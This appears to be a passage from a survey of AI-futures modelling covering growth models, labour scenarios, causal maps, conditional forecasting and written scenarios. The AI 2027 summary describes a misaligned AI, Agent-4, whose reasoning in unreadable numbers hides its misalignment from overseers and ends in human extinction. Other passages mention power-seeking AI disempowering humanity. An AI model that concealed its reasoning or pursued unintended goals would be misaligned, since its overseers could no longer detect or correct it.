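K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, F is land and natural resources, and A is the general level of technology, which GATE holds constant. Z is the total work done across all tasks. For each task i, zᵢ is the number of people working on it, plus the number of digital workers if AI can do the task. The parameter ρ determines how easily extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). At σ = 0 the tasks are perfect complements, like left and right shoes, and whenever σ is below 1, scarce tasks hold back the economy. GATE's default for ρ is −0.65, so σ is about 0.61.

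Each year, an imaginary planner divides the output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital, and divides compute between training and digital workers. The planner aims to maximise the value of a typical household's consumption over time, discounting later consumption by 5 percent a year. Users can change ρ, α, μ, the discount rate, the compute needed for full automation, the returns to research and the cost of expanding quickly. They can also cap training runs or tax hardware to simulate a policy.

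### How much do the remaining tasks matter?

A simple example shows what ρ does. Suppose that output depends only on Z, that AI supplies unlimited amounts of a fraction f of the tasks, and that every worker moves to the tasks left over. Because ρ is negative, the unlimited tasks add nothing to the integral and drop out. Each remaining task gets L/(1 − f) workers, where L is the number of workers per task at the start, so

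Z = ((1 − f) · (L/(1 − f))^ρ)^(1/ρ) = L / (1 − f)^(1/(1−σ))

If tasks are perfect complements, automating a fraction f of them raises output by a factor of 1/(1 − f), the same factor by which labour per task rises in Kwa's model. Automating half of the tasks therefore doubles output. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the factor is 1/(1 − f)², so automating half of the tasks quadruples output. The increase is larger because the abundant tasks also partly replace the scarce ones.

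The same formula gives yearly growth if the share of tasks left to people shrinks at a steady rate:

| ρ | Elasticity σ | Output when AI does half of the tasks | Growth if human tasks shrink 2% a year | Growth if they shrink 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ (perfect complements) | 0 | 2× | 2% | 11% |
| −5 (GATE's minimum) | 0.17 | 2.3× | 2.5% | 13% |
| −1 | 0.5 | 4× | 4% | 23% |
| −0.65 (GATE's default) | 0.61 | 5.8× | 5% | 31% |
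| −0.2 (GATE's maximum) | 0.83 | 64× | 13% | 88% |

Economists who write about AI often call growth above 30 percent a year explosive. With fast automation, the elasticity alone determines whether growth stays well below 30 percent or exceeds it. With slow automation, growth stays within what has happened historically unless the elasticity is near the top of the range.

The evidence on this parameter is poor. GATE's default comes from estimates between 0.45 and 0.87 for the economy as a whole, not for the tasks that AI might take over. In the example, when AI does half of the tasks, output becomes 3.5 times as large if the elasticity is 0.45 and about 200 times as large if it is 0.87.

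These figures are upper limits, since a real economy has a limited number of chips and people do not change jobs instantly. If everyone stayed in their old job, automating half of the tasks would add nothing with perfect complements and would only double output at an elasticity of 0.5. Ordinary capital also limits the gain. With GATE's default of α = 0.35 and a fixed K, a fourfold rise in Z makes output about 2.5 times as large.

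### GATE's results

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that with GATE's default settings, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027. In the model, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and growth passes 30 percent a year when AI has automated roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

The investment results are even more extreme. The planner puts 24 percent of world output, or $25 trillion, into AI in 2025. (Epoch AI's announcement gave 20 percent.) It invests this much because the world pays workers about $50 trillion a year. If AI could do all of that work, getting there even a few years sooner would justify enormous spending.

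Potlogea and Ho tried to make the model's predictions less extreme with three additions. The first assumes that companies capture only part of the value of their research. The second has investors believe there is a 50 percent chance that AI will never automate more than 30 percent of tasks, and the third stops workers from changing tasks. The first two together cut initial investment from 24 to about 15 percent of output. With all three, the economy still grows by 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and growth becomes explosive near full automation.

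Real investors have put far less into compute than GATE's planner does. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reported that the AI boom had doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP, whereas in GATE investment in compute rises about fiftyfold, to more than 10 percent of world GDP. Potlogea and Ho call the 23 percent growth figure extremely unlikely, but take the gap in investment as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. It seems at least as likely that the model is wrong, because its planner assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every task, including manual work without robots, and real investors cannot be sure of this.

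Epoch AI's documentation for GATE warns that the model's outputs are not the organisation's forecasts, that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns, and that some settings produce errors in the optimisation. According to the technical paper, GATE has no prices, wages or interest rates, so it cannot show who gains from automation. It also leaves out training data and any effect of AI on technology in general. The first omission probably makes automation too fast and the second makes growth too slow. In January 2026, Epoch AI (2026) still listed calibration with real-world data as further work.

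### Wages and jobs in three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the parts that GATE leaves out. The paper, which Anthropic's research institute published in September, follows the US economy to the start of 2030 in three scenarios, without assigning them probabilities. In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office work, which employ 62 percent of US workers.

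| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people or firms use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
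| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the substantial scenario, AI affects 30 percent of tasks, people use it for 40 percent of that work, and each use cuts costs by 0.45 log points. Since labour makes up 60 percent of costs, productivity rises by 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032, or about 3 percent. GDP rises by more because higher returns attract extra capital.

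When AI replaces a worker on a task, the pay for that task goes to the owners of capital, even if the saving is small. Displaced workers look for jobs in other occupations, but a software engineer cannot quickly become an electrician, and wages for cognitive work fall too slowly to keep everyone employed. In the extreme scenario, 17.9 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. GDP is almost a third higher than it would be without AI, but labour's share is a quarter lower, so workers as a group earn about the same and nearly all of the gain goes to capital.

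Korinek and colleagues use an elasticity of 0.5 in every scenario, so the range from 2.4 to 15.4 percent growth comes entirely from differences in what AI can do, how widely people use it and how much it raises productivity on each task. In the extreme scenario, AI performs 30 percent of the economy's tasks. Unlimited output from that share would double total output in the bottleneck example, but in the scenario AI only slightly more than doubles productivity on each task. The elasticity matters most when AI is so productive that the remaining tasks are the main constraint.

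The model leaves out some things that would raise output and others that would lower it. It has no robots, and better research does not make AI more capable, so the feedback loop in AI research is missing. Trammell and Korinek, who review the growth literature, conclude that sufficiently advanced AI would probably speed up both production and the discovery of new ideas. But the model also has no recessions or financial crises, and unemployed workers do not reduce demand by spending less.

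A RAND growth model simulates the economy from 2025 to 2045 in an "Agent World", where AI acts on its own and copies itself, and a "Tool World" of narrow systems that help people. In the model, embracing agents makes the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. The AI Futures Project supplements AI 2040 with an economic growth explorer and an economic analysis of its proposed international deal to delay superintelligence. The team recommends the deal and predicts its effects, but doesn't expect it to happen. The growth path is therefore conditional on the deal, and slow growth without the deal wouldn't refute it.

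### Will AI spread slowly or quickly?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow diffusion in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products companies build with them, and the adoption of those products, each of which has its own delays. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system still has to test it, train staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and reorganise its work, and better AI does little to shorten most of these tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic effects to unfold over decades, as they did with electricity.

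Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that once AI can do people's cognitive work, robots will proliferate. From standard data on US industry, Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. The key assumption is that machines can build more machines without waiting for people. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that such growth requires output to rise exactly in proportion to capital. If doubling capital yields even slightly less than double the output, growth eventually slows. GATE represents this dispute with a single input, μ, the importance of land and natural resources. The default is zero, which favours Binder, and users can raise it to 0.3.

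Binder describes what an economy could do after full automation, while Narayanan and Kapoor focus mainly on how long it takes to get there, so both could be right. They disagree about whether AI can remove the obstacles to its own adoption, for example by running new firms that have no old procedures to change.

Survey data partly support both sides. US Census Bureau figures cited by Korinek and colleagues show that 18 percent of American firms, employing 32 percent of workers, used AI in late 2025. That is fast adoption for a technology that few firms had used three years earlier. But most of these firms use AI for only a few tasks, and only some of the time. Korinek and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026 AI affected 14 percent of the economy's tasks and that people used it for about 10 percent of that work, so it was involved in only about 1.4 percent of all paid work. This estimate is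 rough because it relies partly on data about how people use Anthropic's Claude.

With the gains that Korinek and colleagues assume, 1.4 percent of the work raises productivity by only 0.25 to 0.4 percent in total, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. They also find small effects on employment so far and mixed evidence on starting wages in the most exposed jobs. These findings fit the slow-diffusion view and the extreme scenario equally well, because all three scenarios coincide in mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027.

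The share of work that AI performs would separate the scenarios sooner. In the model, by mid-2027 it reaches 1.9 percent in the modest scenario, 2.8 percent in the substantial one and 4.5 percent in the extreme one, and a year later about 3, 5 and 12 percent. That makes it a useful signpost, a measurable sign of which scenario the world is moving toward, provided that someone measures how much of their work people do with AI and not just whether their firm uses it.

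Sarma and colleagues suggest that workforce policy, unlike safety policy, can respond to effects that are already visible in the labour market. That is reasonable in the modest and substantial scenarios, but in the extreme one, a retraining programme that takes eighteen months to set up would have to begin by mid-2028 to be ready at the start of 2030. Even then, it might not achieve much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists predicted that retraining would raise labour force participation by one percentage point if AI progressed rapidly, while unemployment in the extreme scenario rises by eight percentage points.

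## Causal maps and conditional forecasts

Most arguments about the future of AI are written in prose, without equations. An author might argue that companies will automate AI research, that governments will react too late and that people will lose control as a result. A causal map turns such an argument into a graph, with a box for each claim and an arrow from each cause to its effect. Once analysts add probabilities to the map, they can calculate how much a change in one claim's probability would affect the conclusion.

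### From an essay to a graph

The mapmaker starts by splitting the essay into atomic claims, which are too small to accept only in part. "Governments will react too late to an AI emergency" isn't atomic because it assumes that an emergency will happen, that companies will hide the warning signs and that officials will need more time than they get. A reader could accept one of these assumptions and reject another.

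An arrow from one claim to another means that changing the first would change the probability of the second, even if all other causes stayed the same. Leaving out the arrow means assuming that the first claim has no direct effect on the second.

Each claim also has to be resolvable, meaning that people can later agree on whether it came true. "AI takes power away from ordinary people" is too vague. In the Forecasting Research Institute report *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) ask instead whether AI systems will do any of several specific things in some country by 2030, such as freezing assets for over a year in a way that affects at least 1 percent of the population, or keeping at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens out of a national election. Under these criteria, a slow loss of influence might not count if no accounts are frozen and no voters are blocked.

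Finally, the mapmaker adds probabilities. A claim with no causes on the map needs one probability, and any other claim needs one for every combination of its causes. Three yes-or-no causes make eight combinations, and ten make 1,024. A common shortcut is to assume that each cause works independently, so that ten causes need only ten numbers. For example, if one cause would produce the effect with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.5, both together produce it with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. A graph with such probabilities and no loops is a Bayesian network.

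### Building maps by hand and with language models

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an early map of this kind. The team started with a diagram of disagreements by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, reviewed the literature, consulted experts and built software that accepts probability estimates. According to the *Research Proposal* for AMTAIR, a successor that uses language models to build the maps, this process was slow, and adding new research took a lot more work.

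Meyer's 2025 thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, presents a working AMTAIR prototype. A language model extracts the claims and causal links from a text to form a causal map. People can check this map before the model fills in the probabilities, using the text author's numbers where available and estimating the rest. Meyer tested the prototype on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument that power-seeking AI could permanently disempower humanity. AMTAIR generated more than 100 probability questions and built the map in minutes, a job that Meyer estimates might take an expert days.

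The numbers on that map need checking. An excerpt in the thesis's implementation chapter, *AMTAIR*, gives disempowerment a probability of 0.208, and catastrophe a probability of 0.95 if disempowerment happens and zero if it doesn't. These imply a catastrophe probability of about 20 percent (0.95 × 0.208), but the excerpt gives it as 5 percent.

Meyer calls the validation preliminary. In one check, two people separately mapped a paper on near-term AI by hand. Their graphs were nearly the same, but their probabilities differed by up to 30 percentage points, for instance on the chance of nuclear conflict if political decision-making is compromised. Each person took four to six hours, while AMTAIR took less than two minutes. The check shows that people can agree on the structure of an argument, but it is much weaker evidence of AMTAIR's accuracy. Meyer mentions a structural accuracy of 70 to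 80 percent as a level at which the tool might be useful, not as a measured result. The 2025 prototype did not include the live links to forecasting platforms and the public risk monitor promised in the proposal, or the policy simulator mentioned there as a possible later extension.

Radiant, an app from the forecasting platform Metaculus, lets people build their own maps. *Introducing Radiant, a networked forecasting tool for strategic decision-makers* describes a prototype in which users link forecasts in a graph while AI suggests questions and connections. Users can also get forecasts from bots, although *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters still beat individual bots as of May 2026. Early users have mapped research bottlenecks, and Metaculus's consulting clients have used Radiant to study job losses from AI. Metaculus plans to add scenario simulation and expected-value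 calculations, which would help users make decisions based on their maps.

The Compact Institute, a policy organisation, uses Radiant for its Causal Power project, which aims to map well-known accounts of AI's future so that people can compare them. The project is still mainly a proposal. The institute has published its method and a few sample maps, and plans to build four or five full models with feedback from the original authors, attach forecasts and measurable signs to the claims, and test policies on several models at once.

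### A map with three claims

Here is a small map with invented numbers. AI research is automated by 2030 (A) with probability 0.5. Governments make an international agreement on AI (D) with probability 0.3 if A happens and 0.1 if it doesn't. Both A and D affect the probability of a catastrophe (C). The map has four scenarios:

| Scenario | Probability | Chance of catastrophe | Contribution to total risk |
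|---|---|---|---|
| Automation, agreement | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.0150 |
| Automation, no agreement | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.1050 |
| No automation, agreement | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| No automation, no agreement | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0225 |

The total risk is 14.5 percent. A conditional forecast, a forecast of one event given that another happens, uses only the rows where the condition holds. The two rows with an agreement have a total probability of 0.20 and contribute 0.0175 to the risk, so the risk given an agreement is 0.0175/0.20, or 8.75 percent. Without an agreement it is 0.1275/0.80, or 15.9 percent. An official who compares the two forecasts might conclude that an agreement lowers the risk by about 7 points.

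On this map, the agreement itself lowers the risk by 10 percentage points. To calculate this effect, the analyst supposes that someone imposes the agreement whether or not AI research is automated. This removes the arrow from A to D and leaves the probability of A at 0.5. The risk is then 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 7.5 percent. If someone prevents the agreement instead, the risk is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 17.5 percent. Statisticians write the conditional forecast as P(C | D) and the causal one as P(C | do(D)).

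The conditional forecasts understate the effect because governments on this map are more likely to reach an agreement when the danger is already high. The probability that AI research has been automated is 75 percent (0.15/0.20) given only that an agreement exists, and 44 percent given that there is none. The forecasts therefore compare an agreement in a mostly dangerous world with no agreement in a safer one.

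This can even make a useful policy look harmful. Suppose the agreement reduced the risk after automation only from 0.30 to 0.20. Imposing it would cut the total risk from 17.5 to 12.5 percent, but the conditional forecast would be higher with an agreement (16.25 percent) than without one (15.9 percent).

### Why conditional forecasts mislead decision-makers

Sarma and colleagues recommend building forecasts around conditional questions, such as how AI timelines would change under different diplomatic scenarios. Decision-makers need answers to such questions, but they can easily mistake a correlation for a causal effect.

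In *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, the forecasting company FutureSearch asked Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause more than $1 billion in damage if the United States passed a pause on frontier AI training before the end of 2026, and how likely if it did not. The model answered 62 percent with a pause and 8 percent without one. It gave a pause only a 1.5 percent chance and reasoned that Congress would pass one only after a severe shock, which would also make heavy damage likely. The difference between the two forecasts therefore does not show that a pause would make such damage almost eight times as likely.

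Prediction markets have the same problem. In *futarchy*, a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson, a government would choose policies by running markets on their results and refunding all bets on policies it didn't adopt. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, illustrates the problem with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and traders think there is a 59 percent chance that it's heads. The organisers flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund bets on the other. Traders will pay more for B, although A is more likely to land heads, because if others discover that B always lands tails, its price will fall and its buyers will get their money back. Bolton Bailey later ran this as a real market, and traders bid B far above A.

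In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts the example but thinks organisers can avoid the problem. The bias appears when someone decides using information that arrived after traders set the price. Hanson would therefore let insiders trade and have the time of a decision announced just before it is made. In Bailey's market, the nature of coin B was revealed a day before the close, and the final prices did reflect causality.

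The three-claim map contains Hanson's problematic sequence. People make forecasts today, they learn by 2030 whether AI research has been automated, and governments then decide on an agreement. If forecasters waited until they knew automation had happened, their conditional forecasts would be 10 percent with an agreement and 30 percent without one, and the difference would be the agreement's true effect in that case. But a government that needs years to negotiate can't wait that long. A causal map lets it estimate the effect in advance if the map includes the common cause.

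Forecasters can also ask about the effect directly. Metaculus's *Predictions as Public Works Project* raises this possibility, but nobody can check the answer later, because only one of the two scenarios will happen. FutureSearch does something similar by telling its AI forecaster to imagine advising the decision-maker and to forecast each option as a separate hypothetical. FutureSearch says this works when a specific person is deciding, supplies the context, will act soon and cannot easily reverse the choice. Grants usually meet those conditions, but an agreement between many governments that is years away and open to withdrawal does not. FutureSearch also acknowledges that it did not fix its own example of the AI pause.

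Researchers can test causal forecasts in simulated worlds by running the same world with and without a change. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) includes pilot runs in which a simulated country becomes a republic or receives 500 extra units of money. Adding an irrelevant condition to the question, as a control, hardly affected Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy, but the change to a republic made its forecasts much worse. The pilot was small, and a simulated country is far simpler than a real one, but the result is evidence that accuracy on ordinary questions may not carry over to questions about interventions.

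### Finding where two views part

Maps also help people find cruxes, the assumptions that separate their views. For example, in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to diffuse slowly. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, argues that people could lose influence without any sudden takeover, as companies and states come to depend on AI instead of on human workers and citizens.

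Both maps start with more capable AI. In Narayanan and Kapoor's map, organisations adopt it slowly, so institutions have time to adapt and people stay in control. In the other, competition pushes companies and states to adopt it quickly, and people lose their bargaining power. The crux may therefore be whether competition makes institutions hand work to AI faster than they can adapt their safeguards.

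Forecasters can test whether a disagreement is a crux by putting one side's answer into the other side's map. If Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that banks and ministries would hand over most decisions within five years, they would lose much of their reason to expect enough time for adaptation. If Kulveit's group accepted that the process would take forty years, its conclusion might only be delayed, since people can also lose influence slowly. Adoption speed is therefore a stronger crux for Narayanan and Kapoor than for Kulveit's group. To settle it, forecasters would need to measure something like the share of loan or benefit decisions in 2029 that no person reviews.

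Mapmakers may also disagree about where the two views split. On one of the Compact Institute's sample maps, the split is over whether defensive AI will outpace offensive AI. The answer affects whether people can stay in control, but a reader could change their answer without expecting faster or slower adoption.

It helps to know whether people disagree about the probability of a claim or about its effects. Suppose a second analyst accepts every number on the three-claim map except the probability of automation, which they put at 0.1 instead of 0.5. The second analyst then estimates total risk at 6.9 percent and the first at 14.5 percent, and learning whether AI research has been automated would remove the disagreement. Now suppose the second analyst agrees about the probability of automation but thinks the risk is 5 percent in every scenario. If automation happens, the first analyst's estimate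 rises to 24 percent and the gap grows from 9.5 to 19 points, because the two disagree about how dangerous automation is.

McCaslin and colleagues use the *value of discrimination* to measure how much two people can expect the answer to a question to reduce their disagreement. The value is negative if they expect the answer to increase their disagreement.

### Choosing which questions to ask

A large map contains more questions than forecasters have time to answer well. McCaslin and colleagues looked for the most useful ones by building conditional trees, simplified Bayesian networks in which each event makes a final outcome more or less likely. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10 percent likely and would change that estimate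 a lot. The researchers turned these events into 75 resolvable questions.

They ranked the questions by *value of information*, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change a belief about the outcome. For a question X and an outcome C, it is

VOI = P(X) · K(P(C | X), P(C)) + P(not X) · K(P(C | not X), P(C))

K(p, q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

K measures how far the new probability p is from the old probability q. An event that would completely change someone's mind still scores low if it almost certainly won't happen. A question would get the highest possible score if its answer settled the outcome. Dividing a question's score by this maximum gives a percentage that one can compare across forecasters.

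On the three-claim map, the risk of catastrophe is 24 percent if AI research is automated and 5 percent if it isn't. The question about automation has a value of 0.0391 out of a maximum of 0.4139, or 9.5 percent. The question about the agreement scores only 0.9 percent, partly because an agreement is unlikely. The automation question is therefore much more useful for predicting a catastrophe, even though the agreement is what governments could decide on and would cut the risk by 10 points.

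A high score doesn't guarantee that an answer will help with a decision either. Suppose this catastrophe is the emergency the government's response team would handle. The team was worth its cost at any probability above 2 percent. The risk exceeds 2 percent with or without automation, so the answer wouldn't change the decision to build the team.

Eight superforecasters made forecasts on the 75 questions, and the researchers used such forecasts to compare a subset of the questions with popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Among questions that would resolve in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. For later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The top question, about AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050 and an ineffectual response, scored 6.34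 percent of the maximum, while the best platform question scored 0.28 percent. Popular platform questions are a weak comparison, though, because people often choose them for being interesting in themselves and not as signs of something else. Some of the ratings were also made in under a minute.

The top question also has a timing problem for planners. A disaster that kills large numbers of people would be very informative about extinction, but it would come too late to warn of the disaster itself. Value of information doesn't depend on when the answer arrives, so planners have to consider timing separately. McCaslin and colleagues also didn't require the links in their trees to be causal, so their questions can suggest what to watch, but not necessarily what to change.

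Interviewing experts and writing questions this way takes a lot of work, but language models may help. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes a small contest at a 2023 conference in which participants judged questions without knowing who or what had written them. On average, they rated questions from a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 as more informative than those from people in the room.

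### Objections to causal maps

Critics can fairly call the splitting of claims arbitrary. If an argument has four steps and a forecaster gives each a probability of 0.8, the conclusion has a probability of 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. If someone splits every step in two and the forecaster again answers 0.8 each time, the conclusion's probability falls to 17 percent, although the argument is the same. The forecaster should have raised the probability of each smaller step to about 0.89, but people don't reliably make such adjustments. People also divide up the world differently. *The promise of conditional forecasting* gives the example of one person who thinks in terms of general institutional competence and another who judges a government's effectiveness separately in each crisis. It suggests that they make forecasts on each other's maps, which would show whether they still disagree when they use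 the same categories. Forecasters can also estimate the conclusion's probability directly and, if the map gives a very different answer, investigate why.

False precision is harder to avoid. An official who sees "8.75 percent" may forget that someone guessed the inputs. The 30-point disagreement between Meyer's two readers gives an idea of how much those guesses matter. If the risk after automation without an agreement lies anywhere between 0.15 and 0.45, the benefit of imposing the agreement on the three-claim map ranges from 2.5 to 17.5 points. The agreement helps throughout that range, but whether it is worth imposing could depend on where in the range the true risk lies. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which continues the MTAIR work, responds to such disagreement by including the whole distribution of expert opinion instead of a single number. This is less misleading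 than an average, although the truth can still lie outside the range experts believe.

Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, which is awkward because one of the main things to model is AI that improves AI research. A mapmaker can get around this by giving each year its own boxes, so that AI capability in 2027 affects research in 2027, which affects capability in 2028. Another option is a fuzzy cognitive map, which allows loops and gives each arrow a strength instead of a table of probabilities. *The Agentic Leash* (Akash et al., 2026) used language models to extract such a map from a newspaper article on ChatGPT by Henry Kissinger and co-authors, then compared the cycles it settled into with those of a map made by people. A fuzzy cognitive map can show which patterns reinforce themselves, but it doesn't supply the probabilities that the risk calculations above need.

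The most serious objection is that a map may leave out an important cause. The AMTAIR proposal considers five safeguards that each have a 10 percent chance of failing. If they fail independently, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. If all five depend on the same overworked agency and always fail together, that probability is only 10 percent, but any failure leaves no working safeguard. The proposal notes that real failures are probably correlated. Estimating the five probabilities more carefully would not reveal that the map omits the agency.

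As with *The Limits to Growth*, the usual reply is that critics can at least see what a written model leaves out. Language models can also suggest missing steps. *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery* (Allein and Moens, 2026) has models infer the events between a stated cause and its effect, and checks the proposed links against 1,560 scientifically validated causal pairs. This check works for relationships that scientists have already studied, but mapmakers have no such list for an international agreement on automated AI research. A language model trained on the existing literature may well overlook the same causes as the people who wrote it.

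## Written scenarios of AI futures

Written scenarios describe possible AI futures as stories, usually with dates, companies and governments. They show what officials know in a given month and what they do next, whereas a causal map shows only which events make others more likely. Writers build scenarios in two main ways. Some start from the present and repeatedly ask what would happen next. Others first choose the main uncertainties, list the ways they could combine, and write a story for a few of the combinations.

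### Writing forward from the present

The best-known step-by-step scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues), which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Rodriguez and Cox say that millions of people have read it, including US Vice President JD Vance.

The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until it reached an ending. Then it scrapped the draft and started over. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. The team says it wasn't aiming for any particular ending. The first ending it finished became the "race" ending. It then wrote a "slowdown" ending from roughly the same premises because it also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

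In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months. Until the end of 2026, events mostly follow existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. By early 2026, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would without it. China pools its AI research under one company, DeepCent, and steals OpenBrain's Agent-2 model in February 2027. In March, OpenBrain has an AI that outperforms its best programmers, and algorithms improve four times as fast as people alone could manage. The speedup reaches 10 times in June and 50 times in September. By then OpenBrain's Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person, but it is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. DeepCent is close behind OpenBrain at this point.

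AI 2027 has two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 and humans go extinct. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain reins Agent-4 in, but a small group of people ends up with power that nobody can take back. A government that needed eighteen months to set up a response team would have had to start in March 2026 to have it ready by September 2027. In March 2026, AI was speeding up OpenBrain's research only 1.5-fold.

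The team dated the later milestones by estimating how long each step would take human researchers and then adjusting for the help they would get from AI. If a step would take people four years and AI makes research ten times as fast, it takes about five months. The team considers these dates much less reliable than the earlier ones. In the scenario, AI goes from doing most of an engineer's job to beating everyone at everything in about a year, but the team thinks this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

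AI 2027 depends heavily on the assumption that in March 2027, OpenBrain's AI begins to reason in long lists of numbers that people cannot read, instead of in written text. The scenario acknowledges that if the first AIs to automate AI research still reasoned mostly in honest English, people would notice misalignment much more easily and the story would be more optimistic. Planners could therefore use the readability of leading models' reasoning as a signpost.

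Many readers took the title as a forecast that human-level AI would arrive in 2027. In November 2025, the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been its modal (most likely) year and that its median estimates were somewhat later. The two can differ. Suppose a forecaster assigns a 10 percent probability to 2026, 20 percent to 2027, 15 percent to 2028, 10 percent to 2029, and the other 45 percent to later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50 percent. There is also an 80 percent chance that human-level AI arrives in a year other than 2027.

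### A scenario as a recommendation

The same group used this level of detail for a different purpose in *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Companies make all their AI research public, so dozens catch up with the leaders and governments can check what everyone is doing. Each country also deliberately leaves its computing power vulnerable to destruction by the other, which discourages cheating. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen, who worked on both scenarios, describes the aim as spreading development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

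That would still be a fast decade. World GDP in the scenario grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70 percent a year.

The team recommends the deal, which it calls "Plan A", and compares it with four other possible US responses, called B, C, D and S. Readers can doubt that governments would sign the deal or that it would work. Only the second doubt is about the team's predictions, but both matter to someone deciding whether to campaign for the plan.

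A reader commenting on the launch post for *AI 2040* argued that the plan depends on political leaders accepting, by 2028, that they are in a race to superintelligence, and that it leaves out the possibility that the US government simply takes over the AI companies. Someone writing a scenario step by step can easily miss such a branch, because each step has to follow from the previous one and the story needs only one path. Starting with a list of combinations is meant to prevent this.

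### How axes produce scenarios

An axis is an uncertainty with at least two possible outcomes. For the response team, planners might choose three yes-or-no axes:

- Does AI do most AI research by 2030?
- Do companies hide this from the government?
- Does AI diffuse quickly through the economy?

These make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, or cells.

Planners then remove the inconsistent cells. Companies logically can't hide automation that hasn't happened, which eliminates two cells and leaves six. The cell that combines secrecy with fast diffusion should stay, because a company could sell its older systems widely while keeping its best one secret. Removing that cell on the grounds that hospitals can't use a system nobody knows about would be a judgement about plausibility, and published scenario sets contain a lot of these judgements.

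Checking pairs of outcomes is quicker than checking whole cells. If two outcomes on different yes-or-no axes can't occur together, that eliminates a quarter of all cells, however many axes there are.

The choice of axes matters more than this filtering. A useful axis is uncertain, affects the decision and isn't determined by another axis. If diffusion were always fast with automation and always slow without it, answering the first question above would also answer the third, and half of the cells would describe impossible futures.

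### The Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, used this method on a larger scale between August 2024 and April 2025. CFG began with 25 parameters and kept nine. It dropped some, such as a shortage of chips, because they matter mainly through their effect on another parameter, and others, such as job losses, because they are mostly consequences. The nine include whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast, whether anyone can download powerful models, and whether at least 20 countries and regions sign a binding agreement to restrict AI development.

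Nine yes-or-no parameters make 512 cells. CFG gives four examples of combinations it removed:

- a US–China arms race without automated AI research, because governments would be unlikely to treat AI as such a high priority
- one developer a year ahead of everyone else while the US leads China by less than a year, unless there is an international agreement
- no reliable method of aligning very capable AI, but no automated AI research either, because alignment then matters less
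- powerful downloadable models without large-scale misuse

These four rules leave 210 of the 512 cells. CFG reduced those to about ten stories, largely by judging which futures were similar and which mattered most to policymakers. It considered the last combination on the list plausible but thought misuse was more useful to study, so its absence from the set is not evidence against it. The published account also has errors, such as giving that combination a code that actually describes downloadable models *with* inadequate safeguards.

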